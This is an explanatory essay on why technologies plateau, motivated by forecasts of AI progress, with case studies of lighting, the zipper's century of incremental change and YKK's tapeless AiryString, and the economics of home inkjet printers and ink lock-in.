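# Why Technologies Stop Improving, and What This Says About AI Progress

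## What it means for a technology to stop improving

Technologies improve at very different rates. Computer chips got better almost every year for decades, while umbrellas and zippers still look much as they did in the 1950s. Economists, engineers and historians have studied why these rates differ under several names, including stagnation, dominant designs and technology life cycles.

Some fields are harder to improve than others. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, report measured improvement rates of 3 to 65% a year. Performance doubles in 23 years at the lowest rate and in less than a year and a half at the highest. In their model, inventors in every field combine old ideas into new ones, and two features of a field determine how fast it improves. The first is how many other parts a typical part interacts with, because changing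 one part means changing those too. This slows progress more in machines that carry power than in chips. The second is how performance scales with size. Doubling the size of a blast furnace, for instance, cuts its cost by about 40%.

A field that improves by only 3% a year still gets about eight times better in a human lifetime, so the cases where progress ends must have a cause other than slow improvement.

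Many forecasts of AI progress extend a trend in some measure of performance. But the magazine Asterisk argued in *Moore's law may be coming to an end* that the improvement in chips that long drove AI may soon meet physical limits. Forecasters who expect AI progress to stop or continue need a view about what stopped other technologies from improving and whether the same causes apply to AI.

### Four things that can stand still

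People who call a technology stagnant may be talking about a design, a generation, a metric or a function. In lighting, whether progress has stopped depends heavily on which of these they mean.

The *function* is the job a technology does, such as making a room bright enough to see in. Other technologies may do the same job. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, chose lighting for a study of living standards because illumination stays the same over the centuries, whatever produces it. A *design* is a particular arrangement of parts, such as a filament inside a glass bulb. A *generation* is a version based on a new basic design rather than a refinement of the old one. The filament bulb, the fluorescent tube and the LED are three generations. *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* (2025) makes a similar distinction between a new technology, which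 has a new operating principle and requires new skills and materials, and a refinement, which keeps the existing ones. A *metric* is the quantity used to measure improvement, such as brightness or light output per watt.

Household light bulbs have improved a great deal without getting brighter. A 60-watt filament bulb gave roughly 800 lumens (the unit of visible light), and the LED that replaces it gives about the same, because people didn't want far brighter bulbs at home. But the LED uses less than ten watts and lasts for years.

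*Lighting costs near nothing now*, on the website HumanProgress, gives Nordhaus's figures for the efficiency of the filament bulb: 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 and about 14.2 in 1990. That is an average gain of 1.6% a year, though two end points can't show whether it was steady. Fluorescent tubes were about three times as efficient, and by 1951 they produced more of the light in the United States than filament bulbs did, according to the US Department of Energy's history of the light bulb. Anyone who tracked only the filament bulb would have missed the gain from this switch. Such errors can be huge. Nordhaus found that traditional price indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light since about 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600.

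A *plateau*, then, is a period of years in which a chosen metric hardly improves. In an essay on microelectronics published by the OECD, Kressel warned that judging a whole field by one metric can mislead, since engineers may be making gains elsewhere.

The date when a technology's design settled also depends on the level of detail considered. *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) uses the car engine as an example. Car engines share a basic design but differ in their details. The internal combustion engine had beaten steam and electricity by 1902, but the V-8 arrangement of cylinders only became standard in the 1930s, so either date could count as when the design settled.

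### S-curves, one after another

The standard picture of a technology's life is the *S-curve*, or sigmoid, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, then flattens towards a ceiling. *Beyond S-curves* (2022), a paper on forecasting, gives a reason for each bend. A technology begins in niche uses, where it changes slowly. Growth speeds up when it reaches ordinary customers and attracts investors, and firms that ignore it lose out to competitors. Growth slows again when the technology runs into bottlenecks. However, the paper accepts adoption rates and even counts of news articles as measures of a technology's development, when they actually measure its popularity. The adoption curve for refrigerators, for example, flattens once every household owns one, even if refrigerators are still improving.

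Performance can keep rising through a series of S-curves, even though each one ends in a plateau. Suppose each generation of a product improves performance tenfold over ten years, then flattens just as a successor takes over. Performance then rises tenfold every decade for as long as successors keep arriving on time, and the separate bends are barely visible on a chart covering a century. If one successor arrives fifteen years late, the chart shows a fifteen-year plateau.

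*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) argues that, over the long run, the record performance of a whole technology "domain" grows by a roughly constant percentage each year, with random variation. A domain is everything that performs one function using one body of knowledge. In the paper's account, S-curves describe components or single product generations over short periods. Singh and colleagues estimated rates for 1,757 domains, from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 228.8% for some network software. They inferred most of these rates from patent citations. Direct measurements existed for only about 30 domains, and people may be more likely to keep long records for technologies that are improving. Other collections of long records contain plateaus that last for decades.

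Over short periods, even steady progress often consists of jumps separated by flat stretches. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million catalogue records for electronic components to track the best available value of 29 specifications, such as the clock speed of memory chips. They counted an advance as substantial if the best value improved by about 26% or more. Of 63 bursts of substantial advance, 49 lasted a single year. In the three-year windows that began with a substantial advance, the first jump made up on average 79% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Some of this pattern comes from the method, because a record stays flat until something beats it. Still, two or three flat years in a metric are poor evidence that a technology has stopped improving.

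### Sahal's guideposts

In his 1981 book *Patterns of Technological Innovation*, which followed machines such as farm tractors and locomotives over decades, Devendra Sahal offered an explanation for why a generation flattens. His explanation uses the idea of a *technological guidepost*, which TheoryHub's entry of that name describes as a basic design that charts the course of later innovation. A guidepost has a few essential features that stay fixed while engineers add many small improvements around them. *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, summarises the idea as progress stopping when engineers reach the best possible version of the guidepost and starting again when someone introduces a new one.

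The farm tractor is a good example. In Sahal's data, average fuel efficiency improved from 1920 to 1940, then stayed flat until the series ends in 1970. The tractor's basic layout settled at about the same time. *An Engineering Review of the Farm Tractor's Evolution to a Dominant Design* (Díaz Lankenau and Winter, 2019) traces a dominant design that has lasted since the 1940s. But AI Impacts points out that falling fuel prices could weaken the incentive to build more efficient tractors. The efficiency data alone don't show whether engineers had exhausted the design or farmers had stopped caring about fuel.

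A weakness of Sahal's idea is that observers can identify guideposts only in hindsight. *Technological Developments and Factor Substitution in a Complex and Dynamic System* (2010) makes this point when describing his later picture of guideposts as sources high in a mountain landscape, with "innovation avenues" as the valleys below. If the only sign that a design has reached its best version is that progress stopped, then reaching its best version explains very little about why progress stopped. The idea needs an independent reason why the design could not be improved further, or why nobody introduced a new one.

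Engineers keep working on a technology after its design settles. Clark (1985), in *Interaction of design hierarchies*, described how innovation narrows to small refinements once a design is established. According to the research on dominant designs that Murmann and Frenken review, firms also tend to shift their effort from the product to the process of making it, so the product gets cheaper while looking the same.

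### Who pays for the next generation

New generations cost money, and somebody has to expect the money back. A simple *investment rule* captures the decision. Fund the next generation only if

**p × V × s > C**

Here p is the chance that the project succeeds, V is its value to users beyond what they already have, s is the share of that value the investor captures, and C is the cost.

A hypothetical umbrella maker is considering developing a frame that the wind can't turn inside out. It estimates that the project has a 25% chance of success, that success would be worth $400 million to users, and that it would capture one fifth of that value. The expected return is 0.25 × $400 million × 0.2, or $20 million. The project costs $15 million, so the firm goes ahead. In the table, one of these numbers changes at a time.

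| What changes | Term | Expected return | Cost | Funded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | $20m | $15m | Yes |
| Known materials are barely strong enough | p falls to 10% | $8m | $15m | No |
| Ordinary umbrellas already survive most storms | V falls to $200m | $10m | $15m | No |
| Rivals copy the frame within a year | s falls to 10% | $10m | $15m | No |
| Parts suppliers must retool at the firm's expense | C rises to $30m | $20m | $30m | No |

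In every refused case, the expected benefit to users (p × V) is still larger than the cost. The umbrella doesn't get built even though it would be worth building for the world as a whole.

Physics mainly affects p. A *physical limit* is a bound set by natural law on what a given design, or any design, can achieve. The Carnot limit, which caps the share of heat that an engine can turn into work, applies to every heat engine, while the limits of a glowing filament don't apply to other kinds of lamp. If the next step lies beyond a limit, p is zero, and no amount of demand will change that. Before reaching a limit, engineers usually find each step less likely to work and more expensive than the last, so p falls and C rises.

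V falls once a product is good enough. In *The Life Cycle of a Technology*, the design writer Donald Norman argued that early buyers want more performance at almost any price, but that most customers want convenience and value once a technology meets their basic needs. He gives the example of Swatch, which sells watches for their emotional appeal because buyers take accuracy for granted. Watches could be made more accurate, but most wearers would place almost no value on the improvement.

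V can also rise again. After the 1973 oil crisis made household electricity use a pressing issue, lighting engineers set out to shrink the fluorescent tube to fit a home lamp. According to the Department of Energy, researchers at Sylvania started in 1974 and patented a design, but couldn't find a feasible way to produce it. In 1976 Edward Hammer at General Electric worked out how to bend the tube into a spiral, but the company shelved his design because the machinery to mass-produce it cost too much. The lamp was physically possible, but C delayed its production.

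Imitation and a weak position in the supply chain both lower s. M'Hamdi and Jeong note that an improvement can benefit users without repaying the component maker who would have to develop it.

The last term, C, includes *switching costs*, which are what users and makers of connected equipment must spend before they can adopt a new design. They count against the project here because a developer who wants customers often has to cover them through discounts or support, although users may pay them directly. M'Hamdi and Jeong work out the smallest improvement that would justify a switch. It equals the one-time switching cost multiplied by the sum of two yearly rates (the user's discount rate and the rate at which the new product's advantage fades), divided by what one unit of improvement is worth to the user per year. With invented numbers, if switching costs $100, the two rates add up to 20%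 and a unit of improvement is worth $10 a year, the new product must be at least two units better. If the switching cost doubles, it must be four units better. Producing more units lowers the required improvement, since a fixed redesign cost adds less to each unit. M'Hamdi and Jeong suggest this may explain why old components stay on sale, but their catalogues contain no prices or sales figures to test it with.

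The rule leaves out armies, governments and hobbyists, who sometimes pay for new technology without needing to capture any of its value. It also leaves out regulation and war, which can change several terms at once. And nobody knows p or V beforehand, so investors have to guess, and they often rely on each other's guesses.

### When everyone expects failure

*Investor consensus* is a shared belief among those able to fund the next generation of a technology that it will not be profitable, whether or not the belief is right. If the laws of physics rule a machine out, or customers don't want it, the belief is right and investors who stay away avoid losing money.

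In other cases the belief helps to make itself true. In the umbrella example, suppose the new frame needs a special alloy. If suppliers expect the project to go ahead, they develop the alloy, p is 25%, and the expected return of $20 million exceeds the cost of $15 million. If they expect it to be abandoned, they don't develop the alloy, p drops to 5%, and the expected return is only $4 million. Either expectation would turn out to be right, even though the umbrella design is the same.

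The closest well-studied parallel is competition between rival designs. Murmann and Frenken explain that when products get cheaper with scale, or more useful as more people own compatible ones, a design can gain a small early lead by chance, and that lead can then reinforce itself. Firms know this and try to create the lead. JVC licensed its VHS video format to many other manufacturers and beat Sony's Betamax, which had reached the market first. This is evidence that expectations and early commitments can decide which design wins, but it is weaker evidence that they can stop a whole generation from appearing, because companies were going to sell video recorders whichever format won.

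It is hard to tell a correct consensus from a self-fulfilling one, because in both cases there is no product and nobody has seriously tried to make one. A single failed attempt doesn't show which it is, since the missing alloy would make the project fail even if the frame were good. A fair test needs someone with enough money to get the suppliers to take part, and investors who share the consensus have no reason to fund it.

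## The zipper: a design that barely changed for a century

A zipper has two rows of teeth, a slider, and two strips of cloth, called the tape, that hold the teeth and are sewn to the garment. On a classic metal zipper, each tooth has a small bump on one side and a hollow on the other. The slider contains a Y-shaped channel. When the wearer pulls the slider up, the arms of the Y bring the two rows together at an angle, so each tooth slips between two teeth in the opposite row, and the rows leave through the stem locked together. When the wearer pulls it down, a wedge between the arms pushes the teeth apart.

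Unlike a hook and eye, a single pair of zipper teeth can't hold together on its own. A row of teeth stays shut only because each tooth traps the next and something secures both ends. The teeth therefore have to be almost identical and evenly spaced, which makes a zipper very hard to manufacture. For two decades inventors tried to get the same effect with hooks.

### Twenty years of failed fasteners

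Elias Howe, the inventor of the sewing machine, patented a sliding garment fastener in 1851. Its metal clasps ran along the beaded edges of two pieces of cloth. The engineer Petroski argues in *Zippers and Development* that the clasps would have bent and the cloth would have frayed. Howe apparently never tried to sell the fastener. Some historians don't count it as a zipper, because it had no interlocking teeth.

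Whitcomb Judson of Chicago had the idea of a slider that closes a whole row of fasteners in one movement, and he received two patents for it in August 1893. His "clasp locker" for shoes used a row of hooks. It tended to jam, and the wearer had to take the slider off after each use. Robert Friedel, who wrote the standard history of the zipper, suspects in *The History Of The Zipper* (Invention & Technology) that the first version may not have worked at all.

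Lewis Walker, a lawyer from Meadville, Pennsylvania, became a major investor in the company that Judson's supporters set up in 1894. The US Post Office bought twenty mailbags with the fastener and never ordered more. In about 1904, Judson clamped hooks and eyes to the edge of a cloth tape so that a dressmaker could sew in the fastener as one piece. The company sold this version from 1905 under the name C-curity. It often sprang open, and sometimes the slider stuck and the wearer's skirt wouldn't close.

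In 1906 the company hired a Swedish engineer, Gideon Sundback. His first model held better but still came open when it bent. In 1912 he dropped the hooks and tried metal clamps that gripped a beaded strip of cloth, much as Howe had proposed sixty years earlier. The cloth wore out after a few uses. In December 1913 he showed Walker the modern zipper, a fastener with small, scoop-shaped teeth that interlocked. It had ten or eleven teeth per inch, up from about four. The company sold the first ones in October 1914, at four for a dollar, and the patent followed in 1917.

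Sundback also built the machine that made the teeth. It sliced pieces off a Y-shaped wire, stamped a pocket into each piece and pinched the open ends of the Y around the tape, leaving no scrap. The machine mattered as much as the design, since nobody could make such small, uniform parts by hand. Katharina Kuhn-Moos and Henri Forster of Zurich had patented a very similar fastener in Switzerland in 1911, but it seems nobody tried to manufacture it.

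Walker and his partners had paid for about twenty years of development, and they spent almost another twenty looking for customers. Early on, a clothing maker told one of Walker's sons that 18 cents a zipper was too much, but that at 10 cents he would put it in his entire line. Clothing factories would also have had to retrain their workers. The company survived by selling zippers for soldiers' and sailors' money belts, tobacco pouches, and the rubber galoshes that B. F. Goodrich named "Zippers" in 1923. The share of men's summer suits with zippers rose from 6% in 1936 to 20% in 1938. Manufacturers sold about 300 million zippers in 1939 and more than a billion in 1950.

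Walker's spending is hard to justify with the investment rule. After ten years of failures, an outsider would have thought success very unlikely, and not especially valuable either. Buttons, hooks and laces worked, and according to Friedel's book, as quoted by Pocket, there was "no general sense that this was an area begging for improvement". A careful investor would have stopped after the C-curity and missed a product that now sells in the billions. But we remember Walker because the zipper worked. He and his wife's family also put money into Judson's street railway, which ran on compressed air and failed.

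### What changed after 1914

Sundback's zipper and a modern one look alike from across a room, but almost every part of the modern one is different.

| When | What changed | What it improved |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s | Machines stamped teeth from flat wire at 50 a second, or cast them directly onto the tape | Cost |
| 1940s and 1950s | Plastic teeth, then coils | Colour, weight, thinness |
| 1958 | YKK's concealed zipper hid the teeth | Appearance |
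| 1959 and 1964 | YKK built its CM3 and CM6 machines, which made zipper chain at high speed | Cost, consistency |
| 1961 | YKK introduced the moulded plastic teeth it now sells as Vislon | Weight, colour |
| 1983 | YKK sold a watertight and airtight zipper, a type that NASA had first developed for pressure suits | Sealing |
| 2018 to 2020 | YKK sold zippers that are easier to open and close, one of them magnetic | Ease of use |
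| 2024 | YKK announced replaceable parts | Repair |

The largest change was probably the coil zipper, which replaced separate teeth with continuous spirals of plastic filament whose turns interlock. Coil zippers are thinner and more flexible than metal ones, and they now make up most of the world's zipper sales.

YKK, the Japanese company that makes roughly half of the world's zippers, is still improving even the plain metal kind. According to company figures in Pakistan Textile Journal's *YKK Launches YZiP® Light Aluminum Alloy Zipper for Cotton Pants*, one recent model weighs about half as much as the copper-alloy version for jeans. Compared with a conventional aluminium zipper, it slides with about 15% less resistance and withstands about 26% more sideways pull. Few people who wear the trousers will notice these differences. Kohan Textile Journal reported that zippers from YKK's recycled-material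 range now make up more than half of its sales, another change most people won't notice.

Zippers also became much cheaper. The 18 cents that the Walkers asked around 1915 would be about $4 in 2012 money. In 2012 a typical 14-inch nylon zipper from YKK cost a clothing maker about 32 cents, according to a Slate article that the Press Herald reprinted. The price therefore fell by more than 90%, or about 2.6% a year. The comparison is rough, because the two zippers differ in material and perhaps in length. But it puts the zipper close to the slowest of the fields that Basnet and Magee measured, which improved by 3% a year. Measured by price, the zipper kept improving slowly for a century.

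Other things did stall, including the layout of teeth, slider and tape, and the hand movement needed to work them. Most jacket zippers are still awkward to start and still snag. Wearers probably care most about how often zippers break, but there seems to be no long public record of that. Owners of jackets with 1920s-style zippers complain that the sliders bend and the teeth stop engaging. This suggests that reliability has improved a lot, but a few complaints aren't enough to tell by how much.

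### How Talon lost the market to YKK

Walker's company took the name Talon in 1937. By one estimate, it still made seven in ten zippers in the 1960s. Talon lost to YKK in the 1970s, according to Smithsonian Magazine. It employed 4,200 people in Meadville in 1940 but about 500 by the late 1970s, and it left the town in 1994.

Tadao Yoshida founded the firm that became YKK in Tokyo in 1934. A company history quoted on the blog Isegoria says that he "shamelessly copied" Talon's products and machines, though he used aluminium instead of copper. His workers made zippers by hand until 1950, when he imported four chain machines from the United States. YKK patented its own machine in 1953 and started production with the CM6 in 1964. The Japan Society of Mechanical Engineers has since certified the CM6 as part of the country's engineering heritage. YKK also drew its own wire, wove its own tape and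 cast its own sliders. Carryology's *The Company That Zips the Globe* explains that this let Yoshida trace any failure to a particular material or process.

The world's largest zipper maker lost its position to YKK, which sold the same basic design and competed on price, consistency and delivery. This fits the shift from product to process innovation that Murmann and Frenken describe.

### Why the basic design stayed

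The zipper may have stopped changing because Sundback's design is already close to the best possible, at least for clothes. Two rival inventions support this explanation, since both succeeded at other jobs but did not replace the zipper on jackets. The Swiss inventor George de Mestral conceived Velcro in 1948, after studying the burs that stuck to his trousers, and hoped that it would replace the zipper. But Velcro is bulky and noisy, and it wears out with washing. A Danish inventor, Borgda Madsen, replaced the teeth with a pair of long plastic grooves that press together. Petroski reports that this fastener twisted and came apart in clothing. It was excellent on flat objects, and its descendants close Ziploc bags.

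However, no law of physics prevents a better zipper. Mann (1999), in *The (predictable) Evolution of Useful Things*, lists faults that were still common after more than eighty years: zippers leak, snag, trap skin and are hard to clean and to start. Inventors have since reduced some of these. ABC News' *Possibly the Most Radical Innovation to Zippers in Over a Century* (2014) describes a small team that spent six years and made more than 100 prototypes to develop a magnetic catch that guides the pin into place, so that a wearer can close a jacket with one hand. The zipper is therefore "near its best" only in the weaker sense that each remaining fault takes a lot of work to fix and annoys people only a little.

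A second explanation is that zippers cost too little for manufacturers to risk switching to a cheaper one. Meyer, in *The Value of a Zipper*, quotes the Slate article's comparison of a 32-cent zipper with a garment that costs $40 to $65 to manufacture, which makes the zipper less than 1% of the cost. A production manager told Slate that saving eight or nine cents with a competitor's zipper wasn't worth the risk of the zippers popping. The owner of a jeans factory similarly told Marketplace (2014) that a bad zipper can ruin a $150 pair of jeans.

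Suppose that each failed zipper costs a clothing maker $60 in refunds and lost customers. Then a zipper that is nine cents cheaper saves nothing if it causes one extra failure in every 670 garments. By the same arithmetic, clothing makers should be willing to pay up to nine cents more for a zipper that prevents one failure in 670. Price alone doesn't explain why the design stayed, since a maker that spends $50 on a garment could easily spend another 30 cents on the zipper. But nobody knows how often a new design will fail until people have worn and washed it for years. This uncertainty explains why clothing makers accept small changes from a supplier they trust and avoid unfamiliar designs, although the evidence for this comes from only a few of them.

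The best-supported explanation is that clothing factories are set up to sew zippers with tape. The tape is cloth, so any worker with an ordinary sewing machine can stitch it to a garment. Factories have also bought equipment made for zippers with tape. For example, JUKI (2019), a Japanese maker of industrial sewing machines, announced an automatic machine that lines up a zipper with the fly of a pair of jeans and sews it in. Removing the tape means changing how factories sew. Coils, plastic teeth, hidden teeth and magnetic catches could all spread without that change because they kept the tape.

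An invented example of the investment rule shows how much this can matter. A firm has an idea for a jacket zipper that never snags. Clothing makers produce 200 million suitable jackets a year, the improvement is worth 10 cents on each, and the firm expects to stay ahead of its rivals for ten years, so the total value is $200 million. The firm expects a 40% chance of success and thinks it can capture half of the value, so its expected return is 0.4 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $40 million. Development costs $30 million, so the firm goes ahead.

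Now suppose the zipper needs a special sewing machine that costs $10,000 and can sew 40,000 jackets a year. The firm has to provide 5,000 of these machines, for $50 million. It buys them only if the design works, so the expected cost rises by 0.4 × $50 million, or $20 million. This brings the total expected cost to $50 million, and the project is no longer worth funding.

The firm could instead sell only to makers of expensive mountain jackets. They produce 10 million jackets a year, but their customers value the improvement at $2 per jacket. The total value is the same, and 250 machines are enough.

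| Market | Special machines | Expected return | Expected cost | Funded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million ordinary jackets a year | none | $40m | $30m | Yes |
| 200 million ordinary jackets a year | 5,000 | $40m | $50m | No |
| 10 million mountain jackets a year | 250 | $40m | $31m | Yes |

A new design that needs new equipment should therefore appear first in expensive products, where each machine brings in more money, and it may never reach cheap ones.

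The last explanation is that one firm, YKK, dominates the market and has little reason to make its own products obsolete. This has some support, since in 2007 the European Commission fined YKK €150.3 million for fixing prices and sharing markets with two rivals, Coats and Prym, though a court later reduced part of the fine. But the basic design also stayed the same while Talon and YKK were fighting for the market, so a lack of competition can't be the main cause. YKK also spends money on research. YKK (2020) reports ¥20 to ¥23 billion a year for the whole group between 2015 and 2019, or about 3% of sales, although this includes its large windows and doors business.

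A dominant firm can also find it easier to pay for a new design, because it keeps more of the benefit and spreads the cost over more products. YKK (2025) reports sales of 10.04 billion zippers in the year to March 2025. Its fastening business earned ¥433.1 billion, which is no more than ¥43 (under 30 US cents) per zipper, since the total also includes buckles and snaps. At that volume, saving a tenth of a yen on each zipper is worth about ¥1 billion a year. Such savings give YKK a strong reason to keep improving its machines, but less reason to redesign the zipper.

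### AiryString and the hundred-year claim

YKK eventually removed the tape. It began working with JUKI in January 2017, and the two companies announced the result in JUKI's *Joint development of new “tapeless” zipper AiryString™ and dedicated sewing machine* (July 2019). AiryString has teeth and a slider but no cloth strips. A special machine lines up the teeth with the edge of the fabric, feeds both through together and attaches them with a zigzag stitch. YKK showed it at a trade show in 2022, and it became widely known in 2025.

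According to YKK, the garment is lighter and softer, the slider moves more easily, and the factory can skip a sewing step. YKK also says that leaving out the tape saves fibre and the water needed to dye it. YKK sells the zipper, and its claim about friction is based on tests with seven fabrics.

The way YKK sells AiryString shows how large the switching costs are. JUKI makes the sewing machine and YKK leases it to clothing factories, so they don't have to buy equipment that is useful for only one product. YKK's *AiryString®* page adds that YKK supplies every part and works with each customer from the first sewing prototype to the start of production. That is a lot of support for a zipper, which normally costs about 30 cents. A factory that adopts AiryString can't easily switch to another supplier, which should raise YKK's share of the value. Repair shops don't have the machine, and critics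 have complained that nobody will be able to replace a broken AiryString at home.

The early customers fit the invented example. Descente, a Japanese sportswear company, was one of the first. Traversing's *YKK Launches First New Zipper Design With TNF Summit Series Advanced Mountain* (2025) names a parka, a jacket and a hoodie that use AiryString, all from a mountaineering range by The North Face. As of late 2026, there are no public figures for how many garments use AiryString, so nobody outside YKK can say whether it is spreading beyond sportswear and mountaineering clothes.

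Much of the press coverage in 2025 treated YKK's AiryString zipper as the end of a century of stagnation. Traversing called it YKK's first new zipper in roughly 100 years, although the company is less than 100 years old. Gutierrez Chavez (2025) wrote in *Zippers Might Be Getting a Makeover* that the zipper had received "no significant updates" in its history until a few years ago. Critics replied online that YKK had been improving zippers all along.

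The critics are right about zippers in general. The coil changed how the teeth are made, and it now outsells every other type, which AiryString may never do. ABC News had also made nearly the same claim for the magnetic catch eleven years earlier. AiryString does remove a part that had been in almost every zipper since Judson added it in about 1904, but it still closes with a slider and interlocking teeth, so it works on the same principle as Sundback's fastener. It is a much bigger change for the clothing factory than for the wearer.

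### A zipper with three sides

In 1985 William Freeman, then an engineer at Polaroid, answered an advertisement from a fund that offered up to $10,000 for clever prototypes. He proposed a zipper that departed from Sundback's layout by using three strips instead of two. A slider joins the strips into a stiff triangular tube, so the same object can be floppy or rigid. He built one by nailing narrow wooden teeth to belts. The fund rejected the idea, and Freeman patented it and put the prototype in his garage.

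He is now a professor at MIT, where a team revived the design. *Y-zipper* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3D-printed version and software that calculates the shape of the teeth for a straight, bent, coiled or twisted rod. Closing the zipper makes the strips 160 times as resistant to bending. In a durability test, it broke after about 18,000 openings and closings. The team also used it to hold up a tent, which cut the time to pitch it alone from up to six minutes to one minute and twenty seconds.

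MIT News' *It took 40 years for technology to catch up to this zipper* plausibly credits the revival to better manufacturing. Freeman could make the zipper by hand in 1985, but every new shape would have needed its own set of teeth. A 3D printer makes an unusual shape for about the same cost as a plain one. So far the team has made a wrist brace, a tent, a robot and a mechanical flower as demonstrations, but demand is untested. Until somebody sells a product, it is hard to say whether the fund made a mistake in 1985.

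## Home printers: little reason to build a better one

Few people complain about zippers, but people have complained about home printers for decades. In *This is the Modem World* (2012), Fruhlinger asked why printers were "stuck in the 20th century" after he spent a day clearing paper jams and cleaning print heads to produce a wedding brochure. His $60 cartridges ran out after about 50 colour pages. BGR's *Why Home Printers Still Feel So Bad In 2026* (2026) also lists jams, clogged heads and costly ink, along with unreliable wireless connections. People who own home printers would clearly value a better one.

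### Moving ink and paper

Most home printers are inkjets. A print head sweeps from side to side and sprays drops of ink through nozzles thinner than a hair, and rollers move the paper forward after each sweep. In HP's inkjets, a heater behind each nozzle boils a little ink, and the bubble pushes out a drop. A laser printer uses toner, a fine plastic powder. A laser, or a row of small lights, draws the page on a rotating, electrically charged drum. Toner sticks to the drawn parts, the drum passes it to the paper, and a hot roller melts it in place.

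Both kinds of printer have to place marks accurately on a sheet that may be thick, thin, damp or curled. In *Printing is declining*, a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, Vorpal (2025) wondered why hobbyists build their own 3D printers but not paper printers. One reply described an inkjet that prints only three pages a minute, with a head 6 mm tall. The head has to cross each page about 50 times in 20 seconds, at an average of half a metre per second. At 600 dots per inch, it has to fire the right nozzles every 0.042 mm. To print 30 pages a minute, the same head would need to average five metres per second and change direction 25 times a second.

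A faster chip can prepare the page sooner, but it can't reverse a plastic carriage faster, separate two sheets that stick together or keep ink from drying in a nozzle. The methods for making chips have been more useful, because manufacturers can also use them to make print heads with more nozzles, and a taller head needs fewer sweeps to cover the page.

### From $995 to about $90

HP introduced the DeskJet, the first mass-market inkjet, in 1988. It printed two pages a minute (HP, 2013) and cost less than half as much as a laser printer (HP Computer Museum, *DeskJet*). By 1993 the list price had fallen to $365, as HP sold enough printers to make them more cheaply (HPE, *Innovation Gallery*). In 2025, Target sold a DeskJet similar to the current 2921 model (HP, 2026) for $89.99, reduced from $109.99.

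| Year | Model | US price | Black pages per minute | Dots per inch, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | DeskJet | $995 | 2 | 300 |
| 1990 | DeskJet 500 | – | 3 | 300 |
| 1993 | DeskJet | $365 | – | – |
| Late 1990s | DeskJet 694C | $270 | – | 600 |
| 2026 | DeskJet 2921 | about $90 (similar model) | 7.5 | up to 1,200 |

The first DeskJet cost roughly $2,700 in today's money, and the price has since fallen by about 97%, or 9% a year. The new model also scans, copies, prints in colour and connects to a phone. Print speed has risen by only about 3.5% a year.

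Some faults have persisted since 1988. The HP Computer Museum describes that year's model as printing "fuzzy" text compared with a laser printer, and warns that its nozzles clog if it is idle for a month. The testing site RTINGS found similar faults in its *HP DeskJet 2855e Printer Review* (2024). That printer also produced soft, fuzzy black text and could clog when left unused. It printed about seven black pages a minute, or three in colour.

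### Why resolution stopped mattering

People with normal eyesight can separate two points that are about one arcminute apart, or a sixtieth of a degree. At a reading distance of 30 cm, that is

300 mm × tan(1/60°) ≈ 0.087 mm

This spacing corresponds to about 290 dots per inch. The 1988 DeskJet already printed at 300 dots per inch.

Printers still benefit from somewhat higher resolution. The eye notices a small step in a line much more easily than it separates two points, so a diagonal line printed at 300 dots per inch can look like a staircase. A basic inkjet also can't print a pale grey dot, so it makes grey by mixing black dots with white paper. A block of 8 × 8 positions can hold anything from 0 to 64 dots, which gives 65 shades. At 300 dots per inch, the block is 0.68 mm wide and easy to see. At 1,200 it is 0.17 mm wide, and at 2,400 it reaches the one-arcminute limit. Real printers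 arrange dots more cleverly and vary their size, so they can manage with fewer dots per inch.

Beyond that point, readers gain almost nothing from more resolution. But owners would notice a printer that was faster, cheaper to run or less likely to jam.

### Cheap printers and dear ink

Consumer Reports' *Why Is Printer Ink So Expensive?* reports that the HP Envy 4520 sold for $70 but cost an estimated $120 to make, before research and shipping. The research firm IHS Markit made the estimate by taking one apart and pricing every component. HP declined to comment on it, but Enrique Lores, its chief executive at the time, described the same business model in an interview quoted in TechFinitive's *HP CEO*: "We lose money on the hardware, we make money on supplies." In its 2023 financial year, HP took in $11.4 billion from printer supplies and $6.6 billion from printers, including office machines.

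RTINGS lists the black cartridge for the DeskJet 2855e at $17.99 and estimates that it prints 100 pages, or 18 cents a page. The colour cartridge costs $18.99 and lasts for 59 pages, or 32 cents a page. It holds three colours, and the owner has to replace the whole cartridge when any one of them runs out.

A company that sells printers at a loss needs owners to buy its ink. Suppose it loses $50 on each printer and earns $12 on each cartridge, and the average owner uses ten cartridges over the printer's life but buys three of them from rivals. The company earns 7 × $12 − $50, or $34, per printer. Adding a chip and software that win back two of the three lost cartridges would bring in another $24 per printer, before the cost of adding them. The company therefore has more reason to add these than to fit a better paper feed, which shoppers can't see in the store and won't pay extra for.

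| Change | Extra cost per printer | Extra ink profit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock out most rival ink | $1 | $24 | $23 |
| Better paper feed, owner prints the same amount | $10 | $0 | −$10 |
| Better paper feed, owner uses two more cartridges | $10 | $17 | $7 |

The last row assumes that the owner still buys three in ten cartridges from rivals. A more reliable printer can earn the maker more under this model, since a working printer uses more ink than a broken one, but only if the owner has more to print. Locking out rivals raises the maker's share, s, in the investment rule without improving the printer.

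HP restricts the use of rivals' ink. It tells buyers of the 2855e that the printer blocks cartridges with non-HP chips, and that software updates may block cartridges "that previously worked". Buyers who accept its HP+ offer must use HP ink for the life of the printer. HotHardware's *HP CEO Defends Bricking Printers* quotes Lores as wanting fewer "unprofitable customers", meaning people who print little or use other companies' supplies.

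The model also gives makers less reason to save ink. Inkjets spray ink through their nozzles to clean them, and Consumer Reports found that many printers use more than half their ink this way. It estimated that a typical owner would spend $27 a year on ink for one Brother printer and about $280 for an Epson that cost the same. Which?'s *Top five best inkjet printers* reports that cleaning can more than quadruple the cost of printing for people who print a few pages at a time. The Brother shows that makers know how to waste less ink. But part of the price of ink pays for engineering. HP's cartridges often include the print head, so a new cartridge also replaces clogged nozzles.

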